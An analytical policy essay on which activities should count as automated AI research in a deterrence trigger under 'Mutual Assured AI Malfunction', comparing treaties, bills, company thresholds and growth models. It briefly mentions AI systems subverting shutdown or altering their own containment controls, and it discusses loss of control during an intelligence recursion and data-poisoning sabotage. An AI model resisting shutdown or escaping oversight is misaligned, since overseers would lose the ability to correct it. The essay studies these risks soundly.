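# Which activities count as AI research in a threshold between states for automated AI development

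## The proposed trigger and why its scope must be settled

Some strategists propose that a state should threaten to disrupt a rival's AI programme if AI systems in that programme begin doing AI research without people. Such a threat needs a deterrence trigger, an event that the state says or signals it would act against. It also needs a boundary around AI research and development (AI R&D), the work that leads to more capable AI models. That boundary is hard to draw because chip designers, data teams, data-centre engineers and safety researchers all contribute to better AI, and so, less directly, do people who write ordinary software or use AI for chemistry. Strategists have written a good deal about whether the threat would work but very little about which of these activities it should cover.

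### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known version of the proposal is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that a country with AI far beyond its rivals' might build weapons that upset even the nuclear balance, and that a country that lost control of such AI would endanger everyone. Rivals lose in both cases, so Hendrycks and colleagues expect them to sabotage the project before it succeeds, and the prospect of sabotage to hold every side back. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

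The sabotage would escalate in steps. A state would first spy on its rival's laboratories. It might then use hackers or recruited insiders to tamper with training data or corrupt a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), so that an expensive training run produces a mediocre model. The next steps are open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, then missile strikes on data centres, which the three think are probably unnecessary, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI.

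Unlike nuclear deterrence, which relies on retaliation after an attack, MAIM relies on pre-emption, as *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) points out in a reply to critics. The threatening state must assess an unfinished project before any attack, usually from outside, so it needs to know what it is looking for.

### Why the proposal singles out automated AI research

Hendrycks and Khoja name an "intelligence recursion" as the activity worth deterring. Hendrycks and colleagues define it as "fully autonomous AI research and development, distinct from current AI-assisted AI R&D". Fully automated AI research is AI R&D that AI systems carry out without people doing or directing the work, whereas in AI-assisted research people direct the work and AI systems speed it up. The older phrase "recursive self-improvement" suggested one program rewriting itself, but Hendrycks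 and colleagues mean a population of AIs designing the next generation.

Their main reason is speed. Suppose a developer has an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human pace, and makes 10,000 copies of it. In raw working time, that equals a million researchers. The argument holds even with a much smaller speedup. If overall progress were only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. Each generation of AI would then help build the next, creating a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up the work that produces still better AI.

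The speed of a recursion matters to a rival because it affects how quickly a lead can grow. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two critics of MAIM, objected that the United States and China are probably only months apart, so neither could gain a decisive advantage. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a small gap could become overwhelming soon after a recursion begins.

Speed also makes control harder. Current safeguards are only moderately reliable, and nobody can test the later stages of a recursion at full scale without risking a loss of control. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that if people start a full-speed recursion, they will probably lose control of it. They fear that governments would go ahead anyway. Before the first atomic test, Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that officials in an AI race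 might accept a risk above ten percent to avoid falling behind.

Hendrycks and Khoja add the tactical reason that a threat tied to one especially dangerous method gives a rival an incentive to choose a safer one. This seems right, but the incentive works only if the safer method is clearly outside the boundary.

Another critic, David Abecassis, argues that a recursion could finish in days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months to years, and that states could otherwise agree on earlier red lines that leave more time to respond. An earlier red line would fall within AI-assisted research, where people and AI systems work together, and drawing it would require a much more detailed account of what that work involves.

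The definition of a recursion does not supply that account. "Fully autonomous" describes how much people do, but not which work they must have stopped doing. If AI systems design the next generation of chips unaided while people still choose the experiments, the definition does not settle whether AI research has become autonomous or only the chip design that supports it. Hendrycks and Khoja hold that red lines need not be precise, but they would still need an answer for a case this plain.

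### How developers build a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. Building one takes roughly seven steps, which overlap and repeat:

1. Engineers design chips suited to the arithmetic of AI, factories make them, and developers or cloud companies link many thousands of them in data centres.
2. The developer gathers data such as text, code and images, filters out poor material, and has existing models write new examples.
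3. Researchers devise changes to the model's structure or to the training method, try them in experiments on smaller models, and keep the ones that help.
4. The developer trains the model at full scale. Over weeks or months the chips adjust its weights until it predicts its training data well.
5. In post-training, staff turn this raw model into a usable one, for instance by showing it good answers or by setting it tasks and rewarding success.
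6. Testers measure what the model can do and look for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour.
7. The developer runs the finished model, both for customers and for its own staff.

The last step closes the feedback loop, because copies of the model working inside the company can help with all the earlier steps.

Six activities are in dispute: chip design, generating training data, infrastructure engineering, alignment research, ordinary software development and automated science in other fields. Their placement here is based on how the steps work, not on any published classification. Chip design belongs to the first step and is furthest from the model. Generating training data belongs to the second step and also happens in post-training, where models write practice problems and grade the answers. Infrastructure engineering, the work of keeping chips, networks and storage running, supports experiments,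 full-scale training and serving customers.

Alignment research aims to make models behave as their developers or users intend, and it takes place during experiments, post-training and testing. Capabilities research, which aims to make models more able, is not in dispute because any boundary around AI R&D would include it, but it takes place at the same stages and often uses the same methods. Ordinary software development is not a separate stage, though a coding agent that can repair a payroll program can usually repair a training program too. Automated science in other fields begins when somebody uses a finished model to work on proteins or theorems. It becomes part of AI development only if a result, such as a better chip material or a faster algorithm, helps to build the next model.

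### How far automation has gone

The most detailed published evidence comes from Anthropic, whose *When AI builds itself* divides model-building into engineering (code, infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting results, picking the next idea). As of May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. In one research trial, Claude-based agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the performance gap in a week, while the agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours and designed every experiment themselves. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

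Evidence on originality was weaker. *Import AI 467*, by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, describes a study in which researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8, a model from mid-2026, the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents solved the engineering problems, but the papers' own authors rejected both results because they lacked a novel contribution. AI development has since sped up. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026 that AI had advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build the next generation. By early November, Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year before, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026).

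How close this comes to a deterrence trigger depends on the test as well as on which activities count as AI research. A programme meets a whole-process test only when every covered activity runs without people. Anthropic does not meet it, because its staff still set the goals. An any-part test requires only one covered activity to run without people. The project on weak supervisors came close to meeting this test, if alignment research counts as AI research. It is also unclear whether Anthropic's other examples count. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for a class of errors in an API, the interface through which programs exchange requests. On another occasion it traced the setting that was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Anthropic offers both as evidence that AI speeds up AI development, but the API fixes look like maintenance that any software firm might do.

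Even within one company, the meaning of "recursive self-improvement" shifts. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and says that this has not happened. Three months later, in a September essay, Amodei used it for AI's growing part in building its successors, and wrote that this was starting to happen across the industry. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legal speed limits aimed at "full" recursive self-improvement. If a rival government had threatened to act against recursive self-improvement and read the September essay as an admission, it would have had grounds to think it was time to act.

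### The pacing statement and the US–China talks

On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. The software developer Simon Willison puts the number of signatories at 1,324. They included the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence and, as Clark reports, chief scientists and co-founders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. *Pacing the Frontier* says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that competition keeps any company or country from slowing down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but it does not define automated AI development. Fortune (2026) called its language careful and slightly vague, which may partly explain why so many people from competing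 firms could sign it.

The United States and China, the two governments whose programmes matter most, are also talking. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that they agreed in May to hold talks on AI. In September they announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both official texts. The American text refers to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while the Chinese text refers to an "AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that, according to the White House, the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The governments do not explain in either text what an incident is or which research the dialogue concerns.

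According to the American account, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in November that people must stay involved in military decisions made with AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how this would work.

A shared definition would be useful for agreements as well as threats. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, and therefore probably an agreement with China. Hendrycks and Khoja regard deterrence as a realistic route to such agreements. On either view, American and Chinese officials would eventually have to agree on which activities count as AI research.

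### Two errors and what they cost

A definition of AI research can exclude work that matters or include work that doesn't. Little has been written about these errors when the penalty for crossing the threshold is sabotage, and most of the reasoning here is inference from premises by Hendrycks and his co-authors.

Suppose a state threatens to act against automated experiments on model design but leaves out data generation. If generated data drives much of the progress, a rival can fully automate that work and gain most of the speed without setting off the trigger. The rival can also relabel work, describing or reorganising it so that it falls outside the trigger, for example by turning a team that improves training methods into a "reliability" team. The threatening state must then either let the feedback loop it fears continue or attack work it had implicitly allowed.

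If the boundary instead takes in nearly everything, states might attack data centres that only run consumer services. Hendrycks and colleagues already worry about such attacks and propose inspections to prevent them, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site complies. Inspections can establish what a data centre is doing, but not whether that activity should fall within the boundary. A very broad boundary also gives states less reason to comply. Iskander Rehman and colleagues, also critics of MAIM, object that a state loses about as much by halting its own AI programme as by having it sabotaged. This objection is strongest when the threat covers the whole programme, because the rival then has no permitted way to continue.

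Regulators often make both errors, but they can correct them. A company that is wrongly fined can appeal and get its money back, and the regulator can amend the rule. The target of sabotage gets no hearing beforehand and no compensation for a ruined training run or a burnt-out power plant. That target may be a nuclear-armed government that can escalate, and if it sincerely believed its project lay outside the boundary, it will regard the sabotage as an unprovoked attack. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge so that nobody misreads such an act, but that helps only if both sides classify projects the same way.

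Another drawback of covert sabotage is that, unlike a fine, it comes without a stated reason. Training runs often go wrong by themselves, which Hendrycks and colleagues count as useful cover for an attacker. But a laboratory that blames a software bug for its failed run learns nothing about where the boundary lies, and will probably start the same run again.

A state also cannot avoid the problem by acting only in the clearest cases. A regulator who misses an offence can usually punish it later, but Hendrycks and colleagues warn that there may be only one chance to get a recursion right.

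## How existing texts define AI research

Several texts already define AI research, or AI systems able to do it, but most were written for purposes other than deterrence, and those purposes shaped their wording. One group drafted a treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence, members of Congress wrote criminal law, companies wrote rules for their own models, and forecasters wanted something to measure. Listing one task too many is a more serious mistake in a threat than in a forecast, because it may lead a state to sabotage a project its rival thought harmless, while a forecaster would only end up with a slightly misleading chart.

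### A list of activities: the MIRI draft treaty

The most detailed legal wording comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that favours a long halt to the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. David Abecassis is the critic of MAIM who warned that a recursion might take only days or weeks. The draft resembles a deterrence trigger in that members could eventually go beyond sanctions and disrupt a project that broke the rules.

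Article VIII of the draft restricts research that would "materially advance toward ASI" or undermine the checks on compliance. ASI is artificial superintelligence, which Scher and colleagues define as AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. The article names four categories of restricted research:

- better training methods for general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise its capabilities or dramatically cut the computing power it needs;
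- methods for training a model across scattered sites outside monitored facilities, or for evading the treaty's limits on computing;
- advances in the fabrication of AI chips and their components;
- the design of faster or more efficient AI chips.

Application-specific AI, built for one field or task, remains unrestricted as long as the work does not advance general cognitive capabilities. The examples include medical diagnosis, drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and robots for particular jobs.

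The list depends on the treaty's cap on the size of training runs. Members would ban any run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and would approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Better methods would steadily weaken this cap. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. After three years at that rate, a run at the cap would match a model that needed 27 times as much computing at the start. The transformer, the model structure behind today's language models, by itself cut the requirement by a factor of about 7.2, equal to nearly two years of average progress.

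Article VIII therefore blocks ways around the cap, which is why chip design is on the list. A data centre with more efficient chips draws less electricity for the same work, so it is easier to hide from inspectors. Scher and colleagues can restrict chip design without claiming that it is AI research. A state that copied their list into a threat would include the chip entries without the cap and inspections that justify them.

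The qualifying words cause a different problem. Article VIII covers training methods that would "significantly" raise capabilities or "dramatically" reduce computing needs, but Scher and colleagues write in their commentary that the prohibition must cover all research that might make AI more capable or more efficient to train. A 10 percent gain in training efficiency is hardly dramatic, yet twelve such gains in succession multiply to roughly a threefold improvement, which is an average year's progress. Automated researchers could well make progress in many small steps like these. The treaty would have a standing body to interpret and amend the categories, but a state that makes a threat on its own has to get the wording right at the start.

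Article VIII does not mention data generation or alignment research. A new way of generating data would presumably count as a training method if the gains were large enough, but producing more data by a known method might not. The lack of an exemption for alignment research is more surprising, because Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the halt only once the field has a years-long record of solving alignment problems, so they must expect the research to continue. A post-training technique that made models both more obedient and much more capable would fall into the first category, whatever its inventors intended.

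The draft bars members from funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing prohibited research, among other things. This covers a company in one country that employs somebody in a second country to operate chips in a third. A threat against "a rival's programme" would need similar wording, or the rival could avoid it by moving the automated part of the work to a contractor abroad.

For medium-sized training runs, Scher and colleagues instead list what developers may do. Inspectors would check that these runs use only approved techniques, for instance from a whitelist. With a whitelist, they need not decide whether an unfamiliar technique counts as AI research, because any technique not on the list is prohibited. This works for inspectors who can examine the training code, but not for a hostile government watching from outside.

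Article VIII differs most from MAIM in applying equally to people and AI systems. A human team that invents a much better training method breaks the treaty just as an automated one does. Scher and colleagues wanted the halt to begin before any AI could automate AI research, and as of August 2025 they did not think existing models were obviously capable of advancing superintelligence much through their own work. Anthropic's weak-supervision experiment suggests that this assessment is already out of date. A trigger based on automated research requires checking what a finished model is working on, which Scher and colleagues warn is much harder than checking whether somebody is training a new one.

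### A capability: two American bills

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493), which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, defines superintelligence by what an AI system can do. Their one-page summary of the Act describes it as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or would do so after easy modification. AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity also counts. The Act would ban such systems and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written its rules.

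The bill addresses AI research in a second ban, on systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". The sponsors left this ban out of their summary. Del Schlangen quotes the definition in a critical November 2026 article for the libertarian magazine Reason. A precursor is any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and the bill lists six. The first is an ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI R&D. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the others include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, and to modify the system's own functions. The bill would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any one of these characteristics, including use inside a company. Individuals would face up to 20 years in prison for reckless or intentional violations.

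Schlangen's main objection is that the bill would outlaw AI already in use. The sponsors said when they announced the bill that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". If so, those models already have the first trait. Schlangen grants that people could argue about whether current models accelerate research "greatly", but the word "automate" has no such qualifier. The evaluation organisation METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because AI was used in research and development, and a doubling may or may not count as "greatly".

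Whether the objection succeeds depends on how much of the process a model must automate. People still set the goals at Anthropic, so today's models do not meet the first half of the trait if the bill means the whole process. But the sponsors said in a press release that current models already automate research, so they must have meant only part of the process. A press release is not law, but this one is evidence against the narrower reading, which requires a model to automate the whole process.

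Casar said at the launch that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. This does not answer Schlangen, because the general-purpose model that helps a medical researcher is often the same one that writes training code. The new department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to subvert shutdown commands. It is hard to see how a developer could remove a model's capacity to speed up AI research, because that capacity is largely ordinary skill at coding and reasoning.

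If a state worded a threat in this way, its rival could trigger it without doing any AI research. A company that trained a very capable model and used it only to answer customers' questions would already have a system with the forbidden capability. It could comply only by destroying the model or never training it, whereas a threat against an activity would require it only to stop the work. The capability approach does have one practical advantage, because foreign experts can test a model that a company has released but cannot easily find out what its internal agents have been doing.

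In November Casar called for a "skinny bill" that would ban only recursive self-improvement. Asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the broader Act. The phrase "recursive self-improvement" appears in that Act once, without a definition, so the precursor trait has to serve as the definition.

Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill, the Human Control Over AI Act, that would ban models based on what they do. *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports* (Stan, 2026) describes a summary of the bill that Khanna gave to CNBC. The bill would ban models that recursively self-improve. It would also ban models that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls without human involvement. Both bans would last until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity. Under this wording, a company could keep a capable model that did none of these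 things.

The phrase "models that recursively self-improve" may not cover the recursion that Hendrycks and colleagues fear, in which no single AI has to change. A company could argue that its models build other models but do not improve themselves. Khanna, who says he consulted METR and MIRI, probably means to cover this case, but the final bill would have to do so explicitly.

### An effect: the companies' own thresholds

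AI companies' safety policies include thresholds for AI R&D, defined largely by how much AI speeds up progress. Crossing a threshold obliges the company to take precautions, so the companies did not write these definitions to help a foreign government decide when to attack.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's rules for managing severe risks, took effect on 8 July. The earlier version 3 described AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers took this to mean either a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities as a whole improve or a doubling in researchers' productivity, as Anthropic acknowledged when it issued a clearer definition in version 3.1. Anthropic regarded the clarification as minor, which it may have been for the company's own purposes.

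The two meanings imply different boundaries. If AI agents double what each researcher gets done but experiments still have to wait for scarce chips, researchers' productivity doubles while overall progress speeds up by less. If AI systems instead design a much better chip and researchers go on working as before, overall progress may speed up a great deal. If the measure is overall progress, chip design, data generation and infrastructure engineering count to the extent that they contribute to it. If the measure is researchers' productivity, somebody must first decide who is a researcher, and a company that wanted to stay below the threshold could change job titles.

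OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, sets two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For a model that reaches Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

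The Critical threshold for self-improvement includes an effect test, which a model meets if new generations arrive five times faster than before and the acceleration continues for several months. A forum post of the same month, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, examines this test in detail. Its first objection is that about three years' worth of progress will have accumulated by then. At five times the normal pace, that much progress takes a little over seven months. OpenAI also does not define a generational improvement, explain how to compare one release with another, or specify how many months "several" is. It judges its own compliance, and in the safety documentation for its model GPT-5.5, self-improvement was the only tracked risk that no outside evaluator had examined.

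The delay may be tolerable in a company policy that has other safeguards, but not in a deterrence trigger, because a state that waited for several months of fivefold acceleration would probably be too late to pre-empt anything. The forum post proposes that OpenAI instead halt when an independent body finds that a model can complete, half the time, tasks that take a skilled person two months. This would probably give earlier warning, but Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) points out that the test tasks in such measurements leave out much of what researchers do, such as coordinating five projects at once without a clear criterion for success.

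Thresholds based on effects have the advantage that developers cannot evade them by relabelling the work. If a "reliability team" doubles the pace of progress, that counts towards the threshold whatever the team is called. But a faster pace can also come from buying more chips or hiring more people. An outside government that saw new models arriving sooner would have to work out how much of the change was due to AI.

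### A description of the work: Epoch AI's task list

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, has tried to describe what AI researchers do. Economists who study automation usually rely on an American database that breaks about 1,000 occupations into tasks. The database's closest match to a researcher at a frontier company is "Computer and Information Research Scientists". Its first listed task for them is to analyse problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software", which could describe almost anything the company does.

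In June 2026 Epoch AI published a more detailed list of over sixty tasks in six categories, which follow the research cycle at a frontier company. One category, "Run", contains three groups of tasks: monitoring training runs and fixing those that go wrong, keeping large clusters of chips working and in use, and keeping finished models running reliably for users. Epoch AI therefore treats infrastructure engineering as part of AI R&D, even when its purpose is to keep a chatbot available to the public. This breadth is harmless in a forecasting tool, but a threat based on the same list would also cover consumer services.

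Epoch AI considered arranging the tasks by stage of development instead, with headings for initial training, post-training and running finished models. It decided against this partly because tasks such as writing code for experiments would appear under every heading. A treaty or threat that named stages would have the same problem, since identical code might be restricted in one stage and allowed in another.

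Each task also has a score from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. At 3, AI does large parts of the work under close direction. At 4, it completes most of a task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves. At 5, it works from start to finish with little or no human involvement. Epoch AI concedes that the scores are quite subjective, but the scale partly defines the phrase "without people", which is vague in the other texts.

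Epoch AI acknowledges two more limits of the list that matter to anyone using it to draw a boundary. First, some tasks may exist only because people do the work. Human researchers write memos to summarise their findings, for example, but AI systems might share findings in other ways. Second, future systems might make progress in ways that do not resemble human research, and a list based on today's jobs would then miss the most important activity.

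### How the texts treat the disputed activities

The table compares how these definitions treat the six disputed activities. The entries for Article VIII and the bills follow their wording on AI research, and the Epoch AI entries follow the overview that introduces its task list.

| Activity | Article VIII (Scher and colleagues) | Sanders–Casar and Khanna bills | Anthropic and OpenAI effect thresholds | Epoch AI |
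|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Covered, along with fabrication | No mention | Counts if it speeds up progress | No mention |
| Generating training data | No mention; a powerful new method might count as a training method | No mention | Counts if it speeds up progress | No mention |
| Infrastructure engineering | Covered only where it enables decentralised or hidden training | No mention | Counts if it speeds up progress | Covered |
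| Alignment research | No mention; covered if it yields a much more capable general model | No mention | Counts if it speeds up progress | No mention |
| Ordinary software development | No mention; exempt if application-specific | No mention | Counts if it speeds up progress | Experiment code covered; no mention of other software |
| Automated science in other fields | Exempt unless it advances general capabilities | No mention | Counts if it speeds up progress | No mention |

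The only explicit exemption in the table is for application-specific work, and it is conditional. It also overlaps with the restrictions. Scher and colleagues encourage AI for materials science but restrict advances in chip fabrication, so a project that finds a better material for chips would be both encouraged and restricted. In the entries for the company thresholds, "progress" is taken to mean progress in AI capabilities as a whole. If it meant researchers' productivity, most of these entries would depend on who counted as a researcher.

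### Whole-process and any-part tests

Defining a trigger requires both a list of covered activities and a choice between a whole-process test, which is met only when every covered activity runs without people, and an any-part test, which is met when at least one does.

A longer list of covered activities makes the whole-process test harder to meet and the any-part test easier. A programme meets the whole-process test only if every covered activity runs without people, so each addition to the list is another activity that must be automated. It meets the any-part test if at least one covered activity runs without people, so each addition is another way to meet the test.

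A laboratory might have AI systems choose and run all the experiments on model design, while people still design the chips. If the boundary covers only experiments, this laboratory meets both the any-part test and the whole-process test. If the boundary also covers chip design, the same laboratory no longer meets the whole-process test. A broad boundary is therefore the cautious choice only under an any-part test, and a government that added chip design to be safe under a whole-process test would weaken its own threat.

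How finely a list divides the work matters for the same reason. Epoch AI splits a task whenever its parts might be automated at very different times. That is sensible for measurement, but a list of more than sixty tasks would make the whole-process test too hard to meet and the any-part test too easy. A rival could automate every task except writing memos, keep one employee for that, and never meet the whole-process test. A system that restarts crashed training runs could meet the any-part test, though no government would regard that as a reason for sabotage. A usable any-part test needs a short list of activities, each important enough to justify a response by itself. A whole-process test needs a rule to stop a rival from avoiding it by keeping one token employee, for instance by ignoring tasks that the AI systems don't need done.

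Both tests also need a standard for "without people". In Anthropic's weak-supervision project, people chose the problem and the scoring rubric, so the project could be a 4 or a 5 on Epoch AI's scale, depending on whether the assessor counts those choices as part of the task. If the standard is 5, the rival can stay just below it by having someone approve results without reading them.

The definition of a recursion by Hendrycks and colleagues and Anthropic's strict definition of recursive self-improvement are both whole-process tests. Khanna's ban probably is too. None of the three includes a list of activities.

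Article VIII works like an any-part test because research in a single restricted category breaks the treaty, but it has no condition about automation. The first precursor trait in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is an any-part test if "automate" means what its sponsors took it to mean in September, and a whole-process test if it means automating the entire process. The trait's alternative condition, to "greatly accelerate" research, is an effect test like the company thresholds. Epoch AI sets no trigger, though a government could apply either test to its scores.

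Effect tests belong to neither group because the speed of AI development doesn't depend only on how automated it is. People could direct every step and still double the pace with good tools. AI systems could also run the whole process unaided, but so slowly or with so few chips that progress hardly changed. Hendrycks and colleagues mainly fear speed, which an effect test measures directly. But they chose to define the danger by automation, which a state can at least hope to recognise before the acceleration has happened.

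## A test by cause: which work speeds up the next model

A rival has reason to worry about a disputed activity, such as chip design or data generation, only if it brings a more capable model sooner. This suggests a test by cause, under which an activity counts as AI research if automating it would materially shorten the time to a more capable model, soon enough to matter to a rival. The test follows from the fear of rapid AI progress that motivates MAIM, although Hendrycks and colleagues do not propose it.

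Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) give a definition close to this one in *When AI Builds AI*, written after a workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. They define AI R&D as scientific and engineering work that improves the capabilities of AI systems, including the design and manufacture of hardware as far as it contributes to better AI. They also point out that an AI company's research depends on raising money, hiring people and managing office space. All of these help to cause the next model, but automating the management of office space would hardly bring it forward, so the test needs the words "materially" and "soon enough".

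Whether an activity speeds up the next model soon enough to count depends on how long a rival state needs to respond. Its government needs time to notice a change, decide what to do and act, and if its own companies are only months behind, it can also use the time to catch up. An activity that takes five years to produce results leaves time for all of this, but three months may not be enough.

### Three feedback loops

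Researchers at Forethought, a research organisation, have mapped the ways in which AI could speed up its own development. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, distinguish three feedback loops:

- In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, training data, post-training and everything else about a model except the computing power behind it. The main delay is the roughly three months it takes to train a new leading model, though improvements in post-training arrive much faster.
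- In the chip technology loop, AI takes over research and design at companies such as Nvidia, the chip manufacturer TSMC and ASML, which makes chipmaking machines. Factories then produce better chips, with a delay of many months.
- In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and run more chip factories, and even mine the raw materials. A new factory takes years.

Davidson and his co-authors expect AI companies to automate software work first. It is entirely virtual, the companies have plenty of data on how their own staff do it, and it brings benefits soonest.

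The software loop includes data generation, so a threat that excluded it would cover only part of one loop. Ordinary software development and automated science have no loop of their own, though basic materials science contributes to chip research, sometimes after a very long delay.

Davidson and colleagues call their choice of three loops "natural but somewhat arbitrary". Data generation and post-training could each be a separate loop. However finely the work is divided, the time each turn takes still matters. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) estimates that a turn can take anything from seconds, for an AI that redesigns the program supplying its tools and instructions, to decades, for a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking process. He proves that capability cannot grow without limit in a finite time unless the turns shorten towards zero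 fast enough, however much each one adds. He thinks this very unlikely, because every loop probably has some minimum duration. Growth could still speed up enormously before settling at a steady and very fast rate.

Feedback loops that take seconds to complete involve only a tiny part of what makes AI better at research. Ord expects that an AI that kept redesigning its own tools would quickly run out of improvements if the underlying model stayed the same. A government applying the test by cause would therefore have to estimate both how long each cycle of an activity takes and how much it improves AI's ability to do research.

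### When a loop accelerates

Most analyses of the software loop adapt a model that economists use for innovation in general. A clear version appears in a paper whose many authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Let A be the level of AI software and E the amount of research effort. Then, leaving out a constant:

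growth rate of A = E^λ ÷ A^β

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much progress speeds up when research effort increases. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the pace, but λ is lower if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find as the software improves.

Once AI does all the research, better software also means more research effort, because the same chips can run more AI researchers, or better ones. If E rises in proportion to A, the equation becomes:

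growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ−β)

Progress therefore accelerates when λ/β exceeds 1. Below 1, each improvement takes longer than the last and the feedback loop dies out. At exactly 1, growth continues at a constant rate.

In one example, Chan and colleagues set λ to 1.40 and β to 1.01, the averages of estimates for three fields of AI. Each time the software doubles in quality, its growth rate rises by about 31%, so each doubling takes roughly three-quarters as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, progress is ten times as fast after about a year and a half as at the start.

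The estimates behind this example are very uncertain. Ho and Whitfill produced them for Epoch AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) by comparing software progress with the number of published papers, a stand-in for research effort. Their central estimates of λ/β lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% interval for language models runs from 1.07 to 3.21, entirely above the threshold of 1. The intervals for computer vision and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) include 1, and the wider one runs from 0.38 to 2.71.

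The average λ of 1.40 also looks too high. It means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace of progress by about 2.6. Ord, who describes the same model, treats λ as at most 1 because researchers get in each other's way. Computing power grew rapidly over the same years, and Chan and colleagues warn that such estimates may credit researchers with gains that came from more chips.

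Counting papers also brings back the boundary problem. The transformer uses residual connections, a technique that owes a great deal to work on computer vision, so counting only papers on language misses some of the research that improved language models. Counting every computer vision paper would include much research unrelated to language models. Using λ/β to decide which activities count as AI research would therefore be circular, because someone must decide which activities count before calculating it.

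Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill compare the three loops in a companion paper, *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025). They put the equivalent ratio at about 1.2 for software, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, and at perhaps 4 for chip technology. Setting aside regulation and other human obstacles, they roughly estimate a 50% chance that the software loop would accelerate on its own, compared with 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. The ratios add up when loops run together, so the odds rise to about 75% for software and chip technology combined and 90% for all three. By these estimates, chip production is the loop most likely to accelerate, but it is also the slowest, so a government that looked only a year ahead would leave it out.

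Automation could still harm a rival if the ratio is below 1. The ratio determines whether progress keeps accelerating after AI has taken over the research, but the takeover itself could make progress much faster, even without further acceleration.

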